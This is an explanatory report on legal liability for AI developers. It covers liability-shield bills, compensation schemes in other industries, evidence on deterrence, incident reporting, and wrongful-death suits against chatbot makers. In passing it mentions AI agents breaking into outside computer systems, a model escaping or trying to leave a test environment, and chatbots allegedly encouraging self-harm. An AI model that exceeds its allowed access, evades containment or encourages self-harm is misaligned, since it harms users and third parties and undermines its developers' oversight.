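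The thresholds would have produced odd results. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps someone make a nerve agent. The victims' families could sue the developer for negligence if the attack killed 99 people and injured nobody else, but not if it killed 100 and the developer had published its documents. Weil wants to increase damages when an accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, but this bill would have removed liability for negligence once the catastrophe happened.

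Unlike the gun law, the bill was also not limited to civil claims, so a developer could have argued that "held liable" covered state prosecutions for criminal negligence. This might not have mattered much in practice, since most homicide charges require at least recklessness.

OpenAI supported the bill, saying the approach would reduce "the risk of serious harm" while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer also warned legislators about "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (Kyrylenko, 2026, *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*). Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

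Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intention or recklessness is an unusual test for highly dangerous activities, where the company's state of mind typically does not matter. She expected intention to be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get almost complete protection in return for very little.

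The Illinois Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May without a floor vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July, Illinois enacted a different law that requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risks and to pay for yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that the audits start in 2028 and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The law gives victims no new right to sue, but unlike a shield, it doesn't take away rights they already have.

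### The federal proposals

In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, compares the proposed protection to the one gun makers have. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* compares it to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from claims over what their users post, but notes that the two would work differently.

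The framework leaves unclear whether an injured person's damages would count as a penalty. It also has no exceptions like the six in the gun law, so a developer that ignored a clear warning about a user might be as protected as one that had no warning. The protection would not cover a developer whose agent broke into a computer system unprompted, since no third party would have broken the law.

Members of Congress have proposed quite different rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft in June would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Overriding state AI laws would not necessarily stop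 injury suits, most of which rest on older and more general law.

Other proposals would increase liability. Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill in September that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. At a hearing Hawley chaired, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers.

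On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption", and that the best way to guarantee safety was to make them "liable for what they build and generate". FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. That waiver would not protect a developer whose model hurt someone, so Bessent's complaint fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill much better.

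Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent repeated his objection a week later. He argued that a company cannot warn of a 10% chance of human extinction and also ask the government to take over its liability, since the company can slow down whenever it likes. This is a fair objection to the request, but extinction is a poor example of what liability can prevent, because nobody would be left to sue. Bessent's position is also hard to reconcile with the White House's own framework, which would give developers some of the protection he rejects.

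### Shields that pay the victims

Congress has protected some other industries while arranging for their victims to receive money. Vaccine makers and nuclear operators are two examples.

In the early 1980s, parents increasingly blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for brain damage in their children. Lawsuits rose from nine in 1978–1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

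The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a compensation fund, financed by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents. An injured person first claims from the fund and does not have to prove fault. If the injury appears on an official table and began within a set time after the vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The Act capped payments at $250,000 for a death and $250,000 for pain and suffering, on top of medical costs and lost earnings. The fund has paid out about $5 billion.

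A claimant can refuse the award and sue the manufacturer, but the Act bars claims over unavoidable side effects if the company made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court read this as barring all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Manufacturers must report adverse events, and they still need government approval to sell a vaccine.

The nuclear industry has been protected for longer than gun makers. In the 1950s, private companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability for accidents, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set a limit, and Congress has since extended the Act to 2065. Each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused it.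 The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the money runs out. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

| Law or bill | What the industry gets | What it gives in exchange |
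|---|---|---|
| Gun law, 2005 | No civil liability for most criminal misuse | No compensation fund; companies remain liable under six exceptions |
| Vaccine law, 1986 | No liability for unavoidable side effects | A tax on each dose, which pays victims without proof of fault |
| Nuclear law, 1957 | A limit on total liability | Compulsory insurance and a shared pool; few defences after a serious accident |
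| Illinois SB 3444 (not passed) | No liability for the largest harms unless intentional or reckless | A published safety protocol and test summary |

Gun makers gave up the least in return for protection from lawsuits, and the Illinois bill came closest to their arrangement. The bill would have required developers to publish information that could be useful to the public, but it would have given nothing to a family that lost someone in a covered disaster.

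The reason for the vaccine law does not yet apply to AI. Congress acted because lawsuits were driving companies away from a product that public health depended on. No leading AI developer has stopped releasing models for fear of being sued. The nuclear law is a closer match, since the damage from an AI disaster could also exceed what one company or its insurers can pay. In return for similar protection, developers would have to accept similar obligations, including compulsory insurance and an inspector with the power to shut them down.

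A shared pool would also be harder to fund for AI developers. The nuclear pool draws on more than 90 reactors. If six AI developers had to raise the same amount, each would owe about $2.6 billion after a disaster at any one of them.

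## Does the threat of punishment make products safer?

Nobody has shown convincingly that prosecuting companies makes their products safer. There is better evidence that inspections and publicity reduce injuries, while studies of lawsuits have had mixed results. Most of this research concerns workplaces, pollution, aircraft and medicine, and some of it measures only whether companies obeyed the law, not whether anyone got hurt.

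### Penalties for companies

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, found 265 eligible studies of offences ranging from price-fixing to pollution and unsafe workplaces. They grouped the studies by type of measure, such as punitive sanctions or regulatory policy (which includes inspections), but no group covers criminal prosecution alone.

They calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce them. The table gives some of their results for companies. A positive correlation means that companies facing more of the measure broke the law less, and zero means no relationship.

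| Measure | Type of study | Estimates averaged | Average correlation | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Single point in time | 10 | 0.083 | No |
| Punitive sanctions | Over time | 2 | −0.053 | No |
| Regulatory policy | Single point in time | 18 | −0.061 | No |
| Regulatory policy | Over time | 4 | −0.169 | No |
| Several types together | Single point in time | 6 | 0.114 | Yes |

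Even the statistically significant correlation is small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in offending. Regulatory policy appeared much more effective in eight other studies, which compared two groups of companies, so the result depends heavily on the method.

Studies of this kind cannot easily separate cause from effect. A company that often breaks the law attracts more inspections and fines, which can make those measures look useless or even harmful. Simpson and colleagues also found larger deterrent effects in older studies and in non-experimental ones, so some of the encouraging results may come from weak methods. But the results do not prove that punishment fails, since some of the averages come from only two estimates.

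*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016), a later analysis of 80 estimates from 58 studies, again found the most consistent deterrence where authorities combined several types of measure. Regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, and its results were inconsistent. 3ie, an organisation that grades research reviews, has high confidence in the 2014 review but low confidence in the 2016 one. The criminologist John Braithwaite thought the 2016 review's conclusions credible despite the limited data, and singled out inspections as particularly important (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016).

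### Inspections, fines and publicity

The best evidence about inspections comes from California, where the state safety agency randomly chose which workplaces to inspect in some dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no sign of lost jobs. Because the selection was random, the two groups are unlikely to have differed in other important ways, but the study covers only one state.

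Regulatory fines can also influence companies that were not fined. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that after a regulator fined one American pulp or paper mill, water pollution violations across that state's mills fell by about two thirds over the following year. However, regulators did not choose whom to fine at random, and they may have become stricter in other ways at the same time.

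Publicity can have a similar effect. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers with large penalties. The threshold was usually $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. Employers with penalties just above and just below the threshold had probably behaved similarly, but OSHA issued press releases only about those above it.

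In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this difference to study how other workplaces reacted. He found that after a press release, they complied much better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were responding to the risk that workers would demand higher pay or leave if they learned that a workplace was dangerous. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could make press releases less effective. Publicity might also influence AI developers, because they depend on a small number of highly paid researchers who could easily find new jobs. But those researchers are usually not the people an unsafe model would hurt.

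The penalties in Johnson's study were civil, so his findings support Khanna's argument that the government can condemn a company publicly without convicting it. The findings do not show whether a criminal conviction would have worked better.

### Repeat offending after a deal

*Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct*, a study hosted by Columbia Business School, compares how companies behaved after deferred prosecution or similar agreements with how they behaved after guilty pleas. Companies with agreements had less later criminal conduct and accounting misconduct that federal authorities punished, but they were more likely to break regulatory rules.

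Prosecutors may choose to offer agreements to the companies they already expect to reform. Fewer later punishments could also mean that the authorities caught less wrongdoing, not that the companies committed less.

*Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019), a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, argues that such agreements "do not prevent corporate recidivism" and points to large multinationals that have avoided prosecution more than once. This shows that agreements sometimes fail, but not that convictions work better. Boeing broke the terms of its 2021 agreement, but Purdue also committed new crimes after an affiliate had pleaded guilty.

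### South Korea's threat to managers

South Korea has tested personal criminal liability on a much larger scale. Its *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) makes senior managers responsible for setting up systems to prevent deaths and serious injuries. If a worker dies because a manager failed in this duty, the manager faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to one billion won (about $700,000). The Act took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees and for large construction projects. It has also covered businesses with 5 to 49 employees since January 2024.

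This delay allowed Park, Woo and Lee, writing in the American Journal of Industrial Medicine, to compare covered and uncovered businesses. They used national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023 to examine how the difference between the two groups changed once the Act came into force. They found no statistically significant nationwide fall in injuries or deaths. Rates of occupational disease fell in construction, but many such diseases take years to develop, so the Act may not have been the cause. The study covers only two years of enforcement. Smaller businesses also knew the Act would soon apply to them and may have begun to prepare, which would hide some of its effect.

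South Korea's parliamentary research service also found little benefit from the Act. In August 2025 it reported no significant fall in deaths except at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, and it blamed weak enforcement, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. Of 1,252 cases under the Act, 73% were still unresolved. Courts suspended 85.7% of prison sentences, and the average fine was 72.8 million won, or about $50,000. Of 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026, only one went straight to prison, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026).

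The Korean evidence is therefore of little help in predicting what would happen if managers expected prison. In Becker's terms, a severe maximum sentence adds little to the expected sanction when cases take years and judges rarely impose it.

Workplace deaths in South Korea have since fallen. From January to September 2026, the country recorded 366 deaths of the type officials investigate, 19.9% fewer than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026). Xinhua attributes the fall to stricter inspections and better safety measures. Deaths fell by similar proportions in workplaces with more than 50 employees and those with fewer. The Act could have contributed, since it now covers most of both groups, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the inspections using these figures.

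Simple before-and-after comparisons are also misleading because fatal accidents were already falling before the Act came into force. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) shows that they fell from 15.6 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.3 in 2021. *Fewer workers die at industrial sites* (Daum News) reports that deaths fell by another 7.1% in 2023, but that the government declined to credit the Act.

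An earlier Korean reform had more encouraging results. In 2017 the country extended manufacturers' responsibility for workplace safety to contract workers at sites with more than 500 workers in total. This exposed manufacturers to lawsuits and bad publicity when contract workers got hurt. Ha (2021), in *Outsourcing Workplace Safety*, compared sites just above and just below the threshold, in a sample of 298. At the affected sites, 0.25 fewer contract workers died for every 10,000 employed. The affected companies spent more on safety, but also earned lower profits and used fewer contract workers. Because the reform changed several things at once, Ha cannot say how much of the improvement came from the threat of lawsuits.

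Managers can also respond to personal liability by protecting themselves. Soon after the 2022 Act came into force, Asia Business Daily described companies preparing "bulletproof documents" for their bosses instead of preventing accidents. Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, reports that guilty verdicts have most often cited missing procedures for identifying hazards and missing standards for assessing safety managers, so companies have an incentive to write these documents even if they don't make a factory any safer.

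In October 2026 South Korea's legislature added a regulatory penalty. The government will be able to fine a company up to 5% of its operating profit if safety violations kill at least three workers within a year (Kim 2026, for the news site inews24). Opponents warned that the law could bankrupt companies and cost workers their jobs. The law takes effect in April 2027, according to the Herald Business, a Korean newspaper.

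### Do lawsuits make products safer?

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 provided one of the clearest tests of civil liability. It stopped most American lawsuits against makers of small aircraft once the aircraft was more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok used this age limit to compare accidents before and after the protection began. They found that accidents became less likely once owners and pilots could no longer sue the manufacturer, and that owners and pilots appeared to invest more in safety.

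Helland and Tabarrok's explanation is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will pay for the harm. A pilot has a lot of control over whether a small aircraft crashes, so the study is weaker evidence about products that harm people who had no control over them, such as an AI agent that breaks into a business's computers. It also cannot show how liability affects the design of new aircraft, because the maker of a new plane can still be sued over it for almost two decades.

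*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already give makers of widely sold products strong reasons to be careful. It found no statistical evidence that product liability had made small aircraft, cars or the whooping cough vaccine safer. It also estimated that lawyers and administrators cost about one dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

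Goldberg and Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that this argument undervalued the benefits of product liability and gave too little weight to its role in providing redress to injured people. Lawsuits can also reveal facts that a study of accident rates may miss, such as General Motors' hidden change to its ignition switch.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that civil liability can prevent injuries. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examined five American states that limited damages for medical negligence in the mid-2000s. After the limits took effect, preventable injuries to hospital patients rose relative to hospitals in states without new limits. Doctors and hospitals provide a service, though, so manufacturers might react differently.

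Lawsuits can also affect which products companies develop. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Low and moderate costs were associated with more research spending and more new products, and very high costs with less of both. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%. Companies may have been designing safer products to avoid lawsuits, but the study did not measure injuries.

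*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found less innovation in medical implants after liability rose suddenly. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a cheap material for them, because the implant maker had gone bankrupt. Large suppliers then became reluctant to sell materials for permanent implants. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices, though the suppliers' own patents for implant materials did not fall significantly. In 1998, Congress partly shielded suppliers from liability.

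Patents do not show whether a product is safe, and some of the missing inventions may have been dangerous. The case is still relevant to AI developers, who supply general-purpose models to many other companies. If a developer had to pay for every harm a deployer caused, it might refuse to supply hospitals or other customers whose mistakes could be expensive. But liability can also encourage people to invent safer equipment. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), by the same two economists, found that limiting doctors' liability reduced patents for medical devices, probably because doctors had less reason to buy technology that prevents mistakes.

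### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

A company can also respond to legal risk by keeping quiet about dangerous incidents. Aviation regulators have tried to prevent this by protecting people who report their own mistakes.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

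The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it has learned. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

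- the pilot filed a report within ten days;
- the violation was accidental and did not involve a crime or an accident;
- the pilot had the necessary qualifications and no FAA violation in the previous five years.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports, and NASA has used them to warn airlines and airports about particular hazards. The reports don't reliably measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary. Flying has become much safer since the system began in 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain in safety came from reporting.

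There is more direct evidence that legal protection affects how often people report safety problems. Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment in 2001. According to Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003), reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged controllers over a near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, writes in *Just Culture* that controllers' reports fell by half in the following year. These are before-and-after comparisons in single countries, and a count of reports does not measure safety. But both changes fit the theory that people report less when they fear punishment.

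The protection mainly helps individual staff and does not excuse a company that ignores their reports. Air France's failure to learn from its crews' reports was part of the case against it over flight 447. The FAA's promise would not have protected Boeing either, because Boeing admitted deceiving the agency.

### Would protected reporting work for AI developers?

AI developers disclosed many of their 2026 incidents themselves, including some in which agents broke into outside systems. Without these disclosures, outsiders might never have learned of incidents whose only evidence was in the developer's own logs. A developer that expects prosecutors to use its disclosures against it has a reason to publish less or investigate less thoroughly, which is the problem Arlen describes of fines that discourage monitoring.

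Research on cyberattacks suggests that fear of liability can discourage companies from recording safety problems. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers, insurers and security specialists for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that companies often put lawyers in charge of investigating a breach to keep the findings confidential in court. Some lawyers told investigators not to write a full report or put recommendations in writing, which made it harder for the company to fix its weaknesses. The interviews do not show how many breaches this caused, and most of the companies feared civil lawsuits rather than criminal charges.

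Copying the aviation system would only partly help AI developers. The FAA's promise excludes accidents and crimes, so a similar promise would cover an agent that tried to leave a test environment and failed, but perhaps not one that got out and damaged someone else's computers. Anonymity would also be harder to protect. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a few leading AI developers, so rivals could often guess which company a report described. Regulators can check a pilot's account against radar and flight recorders, while an AI developer usually controls the best evidence of what its system did.

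Lawmakers could instead require reports and limit how prosecutors may use them. California's law on catastrophic AI risks requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It exempts the reports from public-records requests but does not give developers immunity. A more protective law could bar prosecutors from using the report as evidence but let them use the underlying logs. This would give some protection to staff who reported honestly, without letting a developer escape a charge by confessing first. Prosecutors could still charge a company that hid an incident, as they did with Gree.

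Developers have a reason to keep good records without such protection. Lawyers advise that a record of a safety decision can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. If a developer can show that it identified a danger, tested for it, compared possible precautions and acted on the results, prosecutors will find it harder to prove that it disregarded the risk. But records would help to convict a developer that wrote down a serious warning and released the model unchanged. Missing records can also count against a company, as they did in the Quality Egg case.

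This advice could produce the same defensive paperwork as in South Korea. A prosecutor or regulator would have to check whether the developer followed its own procedures, for example by comparing the date of a safety test with the date executives approved the release.

No study has yet measured the effect of prosecution on AI safety. The criminal investigations of AI developers began only in 2026, and there are too few for a statistical comparison. Researchers could eventually count the incidents that developers disclose before and after a prosecution, but a fall could mean either that AI systems had become safer or that developers had stopped reporting incidents. To tell the difference, researchers would need incident data from someone other than the developers, such as inspectors or the owners of the systems that AI agents had entered.

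## Can AI developers be sued as makers of a defective product?

Since 2024, families have been suing AI developers over deaths, mostly under product liability law. A family has to show that the chatbot was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. Unlike a heater company, AI developers deny that they sell a product.

### Product, service or speech?

American product liability law developed around physical goods. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, defines a product as tangible property, though it sometimes includes things like electricity. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the Restatement excludes services, even commercial ones, but that the Restatement's notes mention many commentators who wanted courts to treat software as a product. Software often looked like a service because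 companies wrote it for one client or ran it on their own computers. A person injured by a service usually has to prove negligence.

Courts have also refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court in California rejected their claim against the publisher, fearing that strict liability would discourage authors. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had called products because pilots use them like a compass. It also suggested that faulty software might be a product. A chatbot gives advice in words, as the encyclopedia did, but it is also a tool designed by engineers.

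Judges have disagreed about social media for the same reason. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected product liability claims against the platforms but let young users sue for negligence. A month later, in a case with similar facts, a federal judge in Oakland considered each feature separately and allowed some product liability claims.

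### The Garcia ruling

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had close ties to the company.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead, including claims against Google and the founders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about its ideas or expressions. Garcia could therefore claim that the app did not check users' ages properly.

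The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the replies of the chatbot, which runs on a large language model (LLM). According to Futurism, Conway answered that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She left the question open for later in the case, but accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

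No higher court reviewed Conway's ruling. She refused permission for an early appeal, and in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Other judges can follow her reasoning, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

### Testing a chatbot for a design defect

In many states, someone who sues over a design defect must identify a safer alternative design. Suppose a chatbot normally refuses to discuss methods of suicide but refuses less reliably in very long conversations, and a teenager dies after one of them. The family's expert proposes, as the safer design, a separate program that checks every message. After the second clear sign of suicidal intent, it would stop the chatbot, show a crisis line and offer to contact a parent.

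The expert runs stored conversations with suicidal users through both designs. The original gives a dangerous reply in 2% of them and the alternative in 0.2%. If the chatbot has a million such conversations a year, the alternative prevents 18,000 dangerous replies. If one dangerous reply in 1,800 contributes to a death, the alternative prevents ten deaths a year. It costs $20 million a year, including the nuisance to novelists whose harmless conversations it interrupts, or $2 million per death prevented. The alternative looks reasonable, since American transport regulators value preventing a death at more than $13 million.

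The developer would dispute these numbers, especially the link between replies and deaths. It might also argue that cutting off a distressed person can itself do harm. The family must prove that the alternative would probably have prevented this death, not just reduced the average risk, and replaying a conversation cannot show what the teenager would have written after a different reply. The developer also holds the stored conversations, so the family would need a court order to get them.

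California law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 state supreme court decision, a claimant who shows that the design caused the injury can shift the burden to the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Claimants can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

### Raine and the other cases against OpenAI

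Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents claim that the chatbot encouraged self-harm and even instructed him in it, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Their *First Amended Complaint* pleads design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so they could still win on the negligence claims if a judge decided that ChatGPT was a service rather than a product.

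The Raines also allege that OpenAI twice loosened its rules for conversations about suicide in the year before Adam died. If they can prove this, they can point to OpenAI's earlier rules as an alternative design.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that Adam had shown risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That figure may not help OpenAI much, because although it is evidence that Adam received warnings, his parents can reply that the system detected the danger each time and continued the conversation.

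OpenAI added that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18. Misuse is usually a weak defence when the maker could have foreseen it, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will use a popular chatbot without asking their parents.

More families sued in November 2025. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination means that one judge handles the issues the cases share. By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 such cases, and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT was a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest cases is over the suicide of Mathias Habib,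 a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.

Product liability protects bystanders as well as users. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, and both estates have sued. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's case in favour of the one in state court, and accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", Courthouse News reports.

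In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame ChatGPT for her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication and was in effect practising medicine without a licence. The accusation that it practised medicine is hard to reconcile with the product theory, since medical care is a service.

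State governments have avoided the question of whether AI is a product by suing under laws against deceiving consumers, which generally cover services as well as products. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had brought a similar suit in June. A state can compare OpenAI's advertising with its internal records, much as federal prosecutors compared what carmakers knew with what they reported.

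### Does Section 230 protect chatbots?

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online platform as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This protection does not cover anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. Section 230 therefore protects a forum when a user posts dangerous advice there, but when a chatbot composes the advice, its developer seems at least partly responsible for creating it.

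Developers can reply that a chatbot builds its answers from other people's writing and the user's own prompts, as a search engine does. This argument is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page almost word for word, but much less so when it writes a new reply to a suicidal teenager. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect text generated by AI, and the law's two main drafters, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said the same, though none of these remarks binds a court. OpenAI still raised Section 230 as a defence in the Raine case, although Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected that defence for chatbots.

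Claims about a product's design may avoid Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles per hour. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed because it concerned Snap's own design rather than anything users had posted.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle the product question by statute. It classifies AI systems as products and gives injured people a federal right to sue. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes several provisions that would help them:

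- Claimants could win by showing that a design was "manifestly unreasonable", without proposing an alternative.
- A court could infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and did not have solely other causes.
- A developer could not easily argue that a danger was too obvious to need a warning if the user was under 18.
- A deployer, which offers the developer's model in its own service, could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

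The last provision would help victims of developers that can't pay a judgment, but it could also make hospitals and small businesses wary of using AI. The bill would let the deployer recover the developer's share, but that right is worth little if the developer has no money. Opponents warn that unclear liability could deter start-ups, according to the UIC Law Library.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Newer liability bills include Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

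### Europe's new product rules

American courts are divided over whether software is a product, but the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software, including AI systems. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims can recover for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm without proving fault.

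The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or the causal link, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. In the invented chatbot case, the family could use these rules to get the stored conversations and to avoid having to explain exactly why the model failed.

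Developers keep some defences. They can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, and they may use this defence often because models' behaviour is hard to predict. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Its preamble says that information is not a product, so a developer could argue, as in the mushroom case, that the harm came from the content of a reply.

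Each member state has until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into its own law. If a state is late, its residents will generally have to rely on the older national rules, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. Disputes will also arise over chatbots released before the deadline. The preamble treats a substantially modified product as new, so a large enough update could bring an old chatbot under the new rules.

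The directive would not help a business whose computers an AI agent had broken into, because only individuals can claim, and even they cannot recover for property used exclusively for work. It also does not cover a model that escapes during testing, before its developer has placed it on the market. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over a developer's fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, three years after proposing it.

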